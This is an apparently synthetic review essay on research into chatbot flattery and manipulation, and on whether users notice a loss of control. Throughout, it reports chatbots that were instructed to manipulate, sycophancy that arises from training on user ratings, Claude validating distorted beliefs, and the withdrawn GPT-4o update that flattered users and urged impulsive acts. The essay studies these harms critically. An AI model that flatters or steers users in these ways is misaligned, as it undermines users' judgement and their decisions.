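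Telling people that a chatbot is AI may still help those who would otherwise think it was human. For people who already know, these experiments give no reason to expect that the disclosure will reduce the effect of flattery or persuasion. Disclosing a chatbot's aim looks more promising, but it is harder when the flattery comes from engagement optimisation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's instructions, but there may be no instruction to quote if a chatbot learned to flatter from users' ratings. The company could disclose which signals it used in training, though researchers would have to test whether users understood what that implied.

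### Alerts during the conversation

A warning at the start of a chat doesn't tell users which replies to doubt. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate language model detects one of five manipulative patterns, including sycophancy, favouring a brand, and claiming human memories or feelings. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with GPT-4o, which had instructions to use these patterns at ten fixed points. After each one, participants chose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion. They could also flag any message they thought was manipulative.

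The researchers assigned 30 people to each version:

| Version | Manipulative messages flagged | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live alert that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live alert that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible alert significantly reduced how often people followed the suggestions. The two kinds of live alert did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that requiring a reply did harm. It also does not support the researchers' prediction that making people stop and write would protect them most.

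None of the versions significantly increased flagging, and 80% of participants flagged no manipulative messages. Participants' later ratings of how much manipulation had occurred did not differ significantly either. The dismissable alert therefore changed how much people resisted manipulation without measurably changing how much they noticed. But flagging is a doubtful measure of noticing here, because someone who has just seen the dog bark at a message has little reason to flag it too, and people who had received no briefing may not have known what counted as manipulative.

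The alerts were also imprecise. Almost a third of the dismissable alerts came at points where the researchers had not planned any manipulation, although the chatbot may sometimes have produced it anyway. People might have become warier of all the chatbot's suggestions, including good ones. But one comparison suggests that at least some decisions improved. When the chatbot favoured a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, 50% of people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those with dismissable alerts.

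Across all versions, participants flagged only 4% of the sycophantic messages and followed 77% of the suggestions in them, the highest rate for any pattern. Poonsiriwong and colleagues interpret this as flattery strongly shaping choices. That interpretation is too strong, because the chatbot complimented participants and then made a suggestion, and no group received the same suggestion without the compliment. Participants may have just liked the idea. The low flagging rate is better evidence, and suggests that people take compliments for ordinary politeness.

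Smith and colleagues tested a more detailed alert, called DISARM, on 488 Americans. Participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who wanted help with money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on they saw a tag under each manipulative reply. They could open the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

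With DISARM, people moved an average of 3.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points without it. They also rated the advice as more biased (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.3) and were much less likely to think that the chatbot had good intentions. DISARM therefore helped people notice and resist the chatbot's influence, and it increased resistance far more than any banner did.

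A real product may not achieve the same result. In the study, the chatbot chose its tactics before writing each reply, and the tags came directly from that plan. A user's browser would have to work out the tactics from the text, and when Smith and colleagues tried this with a language model, the model's labels barely matched their own. They also did not test DISARM on an honest chatbot, so it is unclear how much good advice people would reject if the tags were wrong. Participants also chose among topics on which they already had little belief in the harmful statement, so they could again resist by roughly keeping their initial views.

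Participants in the DISARM group confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They argued with its advice in 28.4% and showed no resistance in 40.5%, although these figures include messages sent before the first notice. Participants who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, but how often they confronted its motives had no clear relationship with the direction of their change. These are correlations, but they suggest that people can resist without confronting the chatbot about its motives.

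The timing of a disclosure may matter too. When Smith and colleagues revealed the hidden aim at the end, people who had not used DISARM lowered their opinion of the advice, but still rated it more favourably than those who had seen the tags during the chat. This suggests that explaining the aim afterwards may not fully make up for failing to disclose it at the time. In the shopping experiments by Salvi and colleagues, however, labels visible during the conversation did not significantly reduce how often people chose sponsored books, so disclosing during the conversation is not enough by itself.

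DISARM's tags could cover flattery, since it was one of the 17 tactics the chatbot could use. But the tags also described a harmful aim behind it, which a chatbot that has learned to please people may not have. A tag that only read "this reply flatters you" would be more like the banners, but attached to particular sentences. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a tag would change the woman's view of the quarrel.

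### Teaching users how chatbots work

Users could learn enough about chatbots to protect themselves instead of relying on a monitor. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, and then choose which of two acceptable replies a reward model would score higher. The tutorial reproduces, on a small scale, the kind of training that can lead chatbots to flatter users.

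The 274 participants either took this tutorial or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money by any means, or recommended hotels. The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, so a chatbot that normally persuaded 50% of people would persuade about 37% of those who had taken it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 4% to 65%, so the true effect could be very small. No real money was at stake, although participants were told to behave as if it were.

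It is unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, but neither those ratings nor trust in AI predicted who resisted persuasion. Participants did not simply become more suspicious, since those who took the tutorial rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the other group did, even though it prioritised certain "featured" hotels. The study is evidence that training can help people resist persuasion, but not that it helps them notice it. The tutorial seemed to reduce persuasion for the charity as well as for the chatbot that was trying to get people's money, so it may not have made them much better at telling good requests from bad ones.

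Other training has been less successful. The warning-label paper cites an experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025) in which a short lesson on AI did not reduce people's over-reliance on incorrect answers from ChatGPT.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people to change what they typed to a chatbot. The study used GPT-4o without telling it to flatter, which makes the study closer to ordinary use than most. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness for survival, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. They did this twice before training and twice after. GPT-4o tended to build on their mistakes, recommending more wrong items when their first ranking contained more.

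Everyone then watched a short video explaining that chatbots can be sycophantic. One group's second video gave general tips on writing prompts, while the other group's taught them to leave their own assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence.

After the second kind of training, the chatbot's odds of placing a user's wrong item exactly where the user had were about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. But the training did not detectably reduce how often the chatbot repeated wrong items somewhere in its ranking, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. Even the improvement is uncertain because, on a related measure, the chatbot had followed the specially trained group's rankings more closely to begin with, so some of the later fall may have happened without training. The study had only 60 people, so it could also have missed a modest benefit.

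Koyuturk and colleagues tested whether users can make the chatbot itself less sycophantic, and found that they could, but only slightly. They did not measure whether people noticed sycophancy. Both groups had watched the video about it, so the study also cannot show whether general awareness helps.

The approach may still suit personal questions better than survival rankings. The woman could describe the cancelled weekend without saying which person she was, or ask the chatbot to make her friend's case. Unlike a banner, this might give her something new to think about. But she would have to suspect she needed to do this before the chatbot reassured her, and she would still choose which facts to include.

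## Experiments on the sense of control

Warnings and training encourage people to take back control from a chatbot, but people are unlikely to try if they don't feel they have lost it. In some experiments they clearly feel less in control, for instance when software writes their emails. One hypothesis is that people more readily feel a loss of control over actions, such as writing a message, than over judgements, such as who was to blame for a quarrel.

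### How researchers measure the sense of control

Psychologists usually call the sense of control the sense of agency and divide it into two parts. The judgement of agency is a person's considered answer to whether she caused something. The feeling of agency is her background sense that she is the one acting, which she has while she acts. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes this feeling as "phenomenologically thin", meaning that people are barely aware of it, which makes it hard to report.

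| Measure | How it works | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of a single task | Asks, for example, whether the person felt that they had written an email | People can report their sense of control accurately |
| Sense of Agency Scale | General statements, such as "I am in full control of what I do" | Beliefs about oneself in general will register a brief experience |
| Self-efficacy scale | Statements such as "I can rely on my own abilities in difficult situations" | Someone who loses control will also feel less capable |
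| Intentional binding | Estimates of the time between an action and its effect | The two seem closer together when people feel that they caused the effect |

*The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) presents a questionnaire designed to measure lasting beliefs about control. When 91 people answered it again after two months, their scores on its two parts correlated with their earlier scores at 0.78 and 0.74. A measure this stable could miss the effect of one conversation. Scores were only moderately related to general self-efficacy, with no correlation stronger than 0.43, so people's sense of control could change without them feeling less capable.

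Measures of perceived control also depend on how the statements are worded. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) measured perceived control over an AI-guided feed partly by asking whether changes in the content matched people's expectations. Users of a chatbot that always agreed with them might report high control on that question, however much it was steering them.

Intentional binding is used to measure the sense of control without asking people about it. When people press a key that produces a tone, they tend to judge the interval between the two as shorter than it was, and researchers treat the size of this error as a sign of agency. This interpretation is disputed. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites research suggesting that the effect comes from seeing one event as the cause of another, whether or not anyone intended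 it. Tapal and colleagues also note that researchers have often found no correlation between binding and people's ratings of their agency.

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports such a divergence in its second experiment, in which 50 people played an online game where a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. In one version, the player chose the direction with an arrow key, the computer spoke it aloud, and the ghost moved. In the other, the player pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Players mostly said, correctly, that they had caused the movement when they chose the direction and had not when the computer chose it. But their time estimates showed no binding between the spoken command and the movement, and did not differ significantly between the versions.

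Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, found that binding was strongest when people could choose among seven actions and weakest when they had no choice. But measuring binding requires a distinct action followed quickly by a distinct effect, so researchers could hardly use it to study the woman who decides, ten minutes into a conversation, not to write to her friend. For influence of that kind, they have to rely mostly on ratings.

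### Feeling in control and having control

None of these measures shows how much control a person actually has, which depends on whether the result would have been different if she had acted differently. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) set the level of actual control themselves, so they could compare it with people's sense of control. Sixty people used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar, while a computer secretly corrected some or all of their error.

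When the computer corrected a third of the error, people felt more in control than when it corrected none. Their ratings began to decline only when it corrected more than 90%. With full correction the joystick did nothing, and people felt less in control than without help. Ueda and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which help made people feel more in control even when they knew they were getting it.

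People therefore seem to judge their control partly by whether things go the way they want. A flattering chatbot may make its user feel more in control for the same reason, though these experiments involved cursors rather than conversations with a chatbot.

### When the interface makes the loss visible

Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, studied TikTok's video feed rather than a chatbot. They changed two features they describe as designed to maximise engagement: autoplay, which starts each video automatically, and infinite scroll, which keeps the feed from ending. Twenty people aged 21 to 28 browsed their own feeds in a laboratory, spending 4 to 12 minutes on each of four versions. After each version, they filled in the Sense of Agency Scale and estimated how long they had been browsing.

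| Version of the feed | Felt control (out of 7) | Overestimate of time spent | Time between scrolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.56 | 271 seconds | 15.4 seconds |
| Press a button to load more videos | 4.75 | 277 seconds | 17.1 seconds |
| Press play to start each video | 5.25 | 200 seconds | 17.2 seconds |
| Both changes | 5.20 | 187 seconds | 17.9 seconds |

Having to press play significantly raised people's sense of control, but having to load more videos did not. The time estimates, which Monge Roffarello and De Luca used as a rough substitute for binding, are much weaker evidence because they varied enormously between people. Overestimates are also hard to interpret, because people absorbed in an enjoyable task usually underestimate how long it took.

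People felt more in control even though their scrolling speed did not change significantly in any version. Pressing play gave them an extra decision, but TikTok's algorithm still chose which videos to offer. A company could use such a feature to make users feel more in charge without giving them any more influence over what they see.

The study is only modest evidence that people notice a loss of control in ordinary use. The standard feed scored above the midpoint of the scale, and seemed worse only when compared with versions that most users never try. Some participants also didn't want more control. They generally preferred the less effective change, the button for loading more videos, and one said they open TikTok to be carried along.

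Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, tested a tool that took over more of the work. It ran on GPT-4o and was built to save effort, and it was not instructed to flatter. Twelve people in Japan replied to six formal emails in each of three ways: without AI, by telling an AI in their own words what to write, and by answering multiple-choice questions that the AI generated from the incoming email. The AI then drafted a reply from those answers.

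Participants rated their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with one statement about feeling that they had written the replies and another about having controlled the content. Both ratings were significantly lower with the AI's questions than with either alternative. But participants also worked faster, found the task less demanding and were more satisfied with the result. Some said they would use the tool when time was short or an email was unimportant, but would otherwise rather write their own replies. They seem to have noticed that they had less control and decided when that was acceptable.

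The loss of a sense of control was less consistent outside the laboratory. Of eight people who used the tool for formal emails over five days, three reported feeling less agency and control. One felt more like an editor than an author, and another compared the process to an assembly line. Some of the other five said they had checked the drafts carefully or replaced words they would not normally use.

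Feeling less like the author does not necessarily mean that the AI has changed one's message, and one participant said the tool made it easier to express their intentions. But the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues suggest that a writer may know that a machine supplied the words without knowing that it changed her opinion.

### When people take an AI's advice

Advice leaves the final decision to the user, so any loss of control is harder to see. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers instructed the chatbot to give advice and used another model to filter out harmful replies.

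Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of participants who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. The researchers had told everyone to treat the advice with caution, but even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

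The 75.6% is not the proportion of people whom the chatbot swayed, because it may include people who were already planning to do what it advised, such as seeing a doctor. Subtracting the control group's figure doesn't solve this, because that group received advice about different things. People were more likely to follow advice they found surprising, which suggests the chatbot was not just telling them to do what they had planned, but this is a correlation. All the figures also depend on people's own accounts of what they did.

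An overall measure of the chatbot's sycophancy did not predict whether people followed its advice. When the researchers looked at the measure's components separately, people were more likely to follow the advice when the chatbot flattered them more. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and users who are inclined to follow advice may also draw more flattery from a chatbot.

People who discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who discussed hobbies. By the follow-up the groups did not differ, so following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. Luettgau and colleagues do not report whether people felt in charge of their decisions. People who take a friend's advice often keep control of their decisions, and they do not usually feel that they have lost it.

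### Enjoying a chatbot and wanting to return

Habits raise a different problem, because a person can keep wanting something she enjoys less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in building a bond. A company optimising for engagement might produce some of the same behaviour, but the researchers created it directly rather than by training the chatbot on users' approval.

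After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Developers who train on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy such a chatbot after a month.

The results for attachment were different. On average, people felt 6 points sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended. This sadness grew over the month with every version, and slightly faster with the more relationship-seeking ones. Interest in future AI companionship was also 5.8 points higher among participants who used the relationship-seeking versions. A separate trial, in which 1,506 people had only one conversation, found no such effect a month later.

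On a scale from 0 (the unmodified model) to 1 (the most relationship-seeking version), the effects on attachment peaked at around 0.5, and the strongest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 would score 0.28, so commercial chatbots may already be fairly close to the peak.

The gap between enjoying and wanting is less clear than these averages suggest. Sadness grew mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so the increase may partly reflect the end of the study. The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot. 44% did, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single conversation, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. But on average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking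 versions than to the relationship-avoiding ones.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of dependency, meaning their sadness at parting rose while their enjoyment fell. The researchers sorted everyone into four groups by whether each rating rose or fell, so random fluctuation alone would put some people in this group, and the 23% should not be read as the proportion who were becoming dependent. The comparison between versions is more informative, and implies one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

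Using the relationship-seeking versions for four weeks had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. But the main results do not include a rating of how in control people felt of their use, and everyone had a fixed schedule of conversations. The trial therefore cannot show whether people would have returned more often than they intended.

### Evidence that confidence holds up

Regular advice from an AI may wear away people's confidence in their own abilities, but *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that this happens faster when a chatbot has personal information about its users. In this study, which is separate from the manipulation evaluation described earlier, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, one had a profile based on a long questionnaire,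 and one had no personal information.

At the end, people rated their self-efficacy on three statements, such as whether they could solve most problems on their own. The memory group scored 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than the group whose chatbot knew nothing about them, and the profile group scored almost exactly the same as that comparison group. The 95% confidence interval for the memory group's difference runs from about −0.13 to 0.03, so personalisation is unlikely to have had a large effect in so short a time.

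This is good evidence against a rapid loss of confidence caused by personalisation, but not against one caused by AI advice in general. All three groups received AI advice, so an effect common to them would not have appeared in the comparison. Self-efficacy is also a broad belief about one's competence, so a person could keep it while deferring to a chatbot about a particular quarrel.

The other results were mixed:

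- In a test of reliance, participants listed uses for a paperclip and could take suggestions from an AI. Personalisation did not make them accept more impossible suggestions. The memory group did accept more plausible ones, but this was an exploratory result.
- The groups gave similar ratings of how much they had disclosed. Counts from the conversations suggest that disclosures increased faster with the chatbot that remembered, though its higher average narrowly missed significance.
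- Personalisation had no significant effect on how much people regretted sharing information.
- After the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to act on the chatbot's advice than the other group. Willingness then grew in all three.

The result on disclosure is the most relevant to detection, because people may have revealed more without thinking of their conversations as more intimate. But both results could be accurate, since a count of disclosures is not a measure of intimacy. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people noticed whether a chatbot had a memory, rating it 84 out of 100 for memory when it had one and 33 when it did not. They also saw personalisation that was not there. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the others.

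### Do people notice a loss of control over actions more readily?

When researchers asked people about their sense of control, they reported less of it when TikTok started their videos or an AI drafted their emails. The study of people who took a chatbot's advice reports no similar finding, but it also doesn't report asking about control. The difference between the studies therefore doesn't show that people failed to notice a loss of control when they took the advice, so it doesn't support the hypothesis.

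In the joystick experiments, people failed to notice that they had lost most of their control over a simple action. But people sometimes do report influence on their decisions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, personalisation changed what people did without changing how much they liked or trusted the AI. Yet people whose AI used information about their personal context reported feeling more influenced by the AI.

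The visibility of the automation may explain the results better than the difference between actions and judgements. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* reports an experiment in which a flight simulator openly took over the steps of avoiding a collision one by one, starting with the decision about which way to steer. Participants felt less in control as automation increased. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes a similar limit for actions. When a computer helped people to point a mouse, binding persisted with mild help but weakened significantly with more.

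On this account, people notice when a step they expect to take disappears, but may not notice help that leaves every step in place and produces a result they like. Flattery usually doesn't remove any steps. The woman who cancelled on her friend still reads the advice, weighs it and decides for herself not to write.

None of these experiments compares the two kinds of loss directly. A study could do so by having people send a message to someone they had quarrelled with. In the action version, the participant would decide whether to apologise, and an AI would word the message, making it warmer or colder at random. In the judgement version, the AI would first argue for or against apologising, also at random, and the participant would write the message herself. Independent readers would rate how conciliatory each message was. The difference in ratings between the AI's two settings would measure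 its effect, and the researchers could adjust the two versions until this effect was the same size in both.

Everyone, including comparison groups who did each task without the AI's influence, would then rate how far the message was their own doing. If people feel a loss of control over actions more readily, their ratings should drop further in the action version, even though the AI had affected both messages equally. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two drops in ratings, the experiment would need roughly 800 people in each of four groups.

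The researchers would also need to make the AI's contribution equally visible in both versions, or they would repeat the main weakness of the existing comparison. Finally, they could let participants revise their messages without the AI. How much participants changed might not match how much control they felt they had lost.

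## What records of real use show

An experiment of that kind would still use a task chosen by researchers. Records of real use show what people bring to chatbots unprompted, sometimes over several years, but nobody assigned these people to a chatbot at random or asked what they thought beforehand. Most of the records come from the commercial products Claude and ChatGPT, not from chatbots that researchers had instructed to flatter. Developers train such products partly on people's approval but also on much else, so any flattery in the records may not result from engagement optimisation.

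### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", which is how far a conversation could lead to one of three problems:

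- In reality distortion, the chatbot encourages false beliefs. A severe case would be confirming a delusion about a government plot.
- In value judgement distortion, the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong, for example by asking it whether she is a good person.
- In action distortion, the user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values, such as what to say to a partner.

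One language model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each problem. More than 95% of the ratings in a test set were within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". Anthropic's own summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

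| Type of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The study's figure of fewer than one severe case per thousand conversations applies to each type separately. If no conversation had more than one type of severe case, about 1 in 700 would have one. The milder categories are more relevant to everyday flattery. The woman's conversation about her cancelled weekend would probably count as mild or moderate.

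The rates also vary widely by subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, although a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. About 40% of all conversations involved software, which helps explain why the overall rates are so low.

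Reality distortion most often happened through flattery, with Claude validating what the user already believed. Claude seldom invented false information. The beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking, but users' own identity and abilities were also common subjects. In value judgement distortion, one of the most common questions was whether the user had behaved rightly. Users usually asked for these verdicts and seldom challenged them. These patterns are less certain than the overall rates because they come from a model's summaries of groups of similar conversations, and the researchers noticed that the summaries were not always accurate.

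Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured flattery more directly, in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. A language model judged that 9% of these conversations contained sycophancy, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality did. Sycophancy was twice as common when users had pushed back against Claude (18%) as when they had not (9%). A user who argues until the chatbot agrees may well think she has persuaded it, as one of Sun and Wang's participants did.

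Anthropic used these findings to train newer models. It tested them on the openings of real conversations in which older models had flattered the user. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The models differed in other ways too, so the new training may not account for all of the improvement.

To look for changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the increase.

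The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase took months, and the people who chose to rate conversations may have changed. As chatbots make fewer obvious mistakes, users report fewer of them, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. The trend is therefore weak evidence that chatbots were gaining influence over their users.

### High ratings and later regret

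For all three types, rated conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. This fits the experiments in which people preferred flattering replies, and it may mean that users had not noticed anything wrong.

The ratings cannot establish whether users noticed the influence. Sharma and colleagues reason that users would give lower ratings if they found disempowerment potential both noticeable and unpleasant. High ratings could therefore mean that users did not notice it or that they did not mind. Someone who sees that a chatbot is taking her side may be glad of the support. The rating also applies to a whole conversation, so a user may be approving of a well-written message rather than the flattery in it. Users also usually give the rating before they know how their decisions will turn out.

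A few conversations included what happened next. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. The researchers found no such signs for value judgements. They consider these figures a lower bound, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to return and say so.

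In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages, often to partners or relatives, that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately and said the words had not felt like their own. In another group of about 50, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories. Some lost money or damaged relationships as a result, but most continued to believe the theories.

The ratings followed the same pattern. They were below average when users seemed to have acted or made value judgements against their own values, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs. The method partly guarantees this result, though it may also be true, as the ratings suggest, that people recognise influence more readily when it leads to a regrettable act than when it leads to a false belief. The model often identified distorted actions by users' expressions of regret, and distorted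 beliefs by enthusiastic remarks such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes. It would tend to miss people who never regretted acting on bad advice and people who quietly abandoned a false belief.

Still, the regretful users are some of the best evidence in these records that people can recognise an AI's influence on themselves. Many of them had seen a message go wrong. But the woman who decides not to write to her friend gets no angry reply to make her reconsider, and she can easily take continued silence as proof that the friend is unreasonable.

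### Whether people know what they ask for

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, compared people's descriptions of how they use chatbots with their actual chat histories. This is the closest thing to a field test of self-knowledge in this area. They define using a chatbot as an "oracle" as treating it as an authority on a subjective personal question. They distinguish four oracle roles, each paired with a role that leaves the judgement to the user.

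| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why is she ignoring me?" | Contextualizer: "What are some reasons people go quiet?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Was I wrong to cancel?" | Deliberator: "How might each of us see this?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I apologise?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
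| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write her a message." | Editor: "Make my draft warmer." |

A language model sorted messages into these roles, and agreed with two human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The researchers first applied the model to about 68,000 messages from two public collections, one from 2023–24 and one from 2026. Most fitted none of the roles. More than 90% of those that asked the chatbot to explain people or judge right and wrong cast it as an oracle, compared with about half of those about choosing or writing.

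People therefore seem most likely to ask for a verdict on questions that bear on how they see themselves. But "Was I wrong?" is also the natural way to ask, and people say it to friends without intending to accept whatever the friend answers.

For the test of self-knowledge, 52 American adults donated an analysis of their ChatGPT or Claude histories, covering 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Beforehand, they had picked out which of eight descriptions, one for each role, matched their use of AI over the past six months, and ranked them by frequency. The rankings were often wrong:

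- Only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most frequent role. Random guessing among eight roles would produce six or seven correct answers.
- When an oracle role was among a person's three most frequent, that person placed it in the bottom three or left it out 48% of the time. For the alternative roles, the figure was 17%.
- Across the group, asking the chatbot to decide was the most common role but came fourth in people's own accounts. Asking it to lay out considerations came second in their accounts but was second to last in reality.

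The errors were mostly flattering, since participants believed they did more of their own thinking than their messages suggested. But some of the mismatch probably comes from how the survey described the roles. It described the Deliberator role as helping the user "get more information to make a judgment". Someone who often looked up facts before deciding might reasonably choose this description, but the model excluded factual questions.

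The survey also asked about six months, while some histories covered several years. This difference is unlikely to explain why people underestimated their oracle use. Oracle use became more common over time, so including older messages should make it look rarer than it was recently.

The sample is a more serious limitation. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. All 52 regularly used chatbots for personal matters and had completed more than 50 conversations. People who use chatbots less might describe their habits more accurately because they have less to remember, or less accurately because they have thought less about those habits.

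After donating, participants saw charts of their own use. All but one accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" When asked about their current use of AI, 23 said it was more than they wanted, 25 said it was about right and 4 said it was less. When asked for one change they would make, 19 said they intended to rely less on chatbots as oracles.

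The charts may have encouraged this reaction because they contrasted "Tell me what to think or do" with "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of the first. The researchers did not ask how satisfied people were before seeing the charts, or check whether anyone later changed their habits.

The study shows that people misdescribe what they ask for, which is different from failing to recognise an influence, since someone could ask for verdicts and ignore them. But users who want to be careful about handing over their judgement have to know when they are doing it, and many of these participants apparently did not.

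Cheng, Lam and colleagues also found that a chatbot's behaviour can change what people ask of it. They analysed the messages from the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Oracle messages made up 5.4% of messages with the flattering version, 5.5% with the challenging one and 4.4% with the neutral one. With the flattering version, the share grew significantly over the three weeks. Since the challenging version had a similar overall effect, the cause may be that the chatbot takes a side, whether or not it is the user's. A user would find it very hard to notice a difference of about one message in a hundred.

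### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users sometimes notice flattery. The best-known case is an update to ChatGPT's model GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew within a week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced the withdrawal and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable replies. This is the clearest link between engagement optimisation and flattery in a real product. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it does not show how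 much the ratings contributed, because the changes were released together.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It launched the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well.

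OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after monitoring early use and users' feedback, it had decided that the model was not behaving acceptably. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI said the update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first account, it thanked everyone who had spoken up.

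Users had therefore noticed something that the company's tests had missed, even though the people who tried the update beforehand had liked it. The trial measured average approval, which can be high even if a minority strongly dislikes a model. People may also enjoy compliments at first but become irritated when they are repeated many times.

This flattery was probably unusually easy to notice because it increased suddenly, so regular users could compare the new version with the one they had used days earlier. They could also read other people's complaints. If a company increased flattery by the same amount over a year, users would see no clear contrast and have no obvious moment to start complaining.

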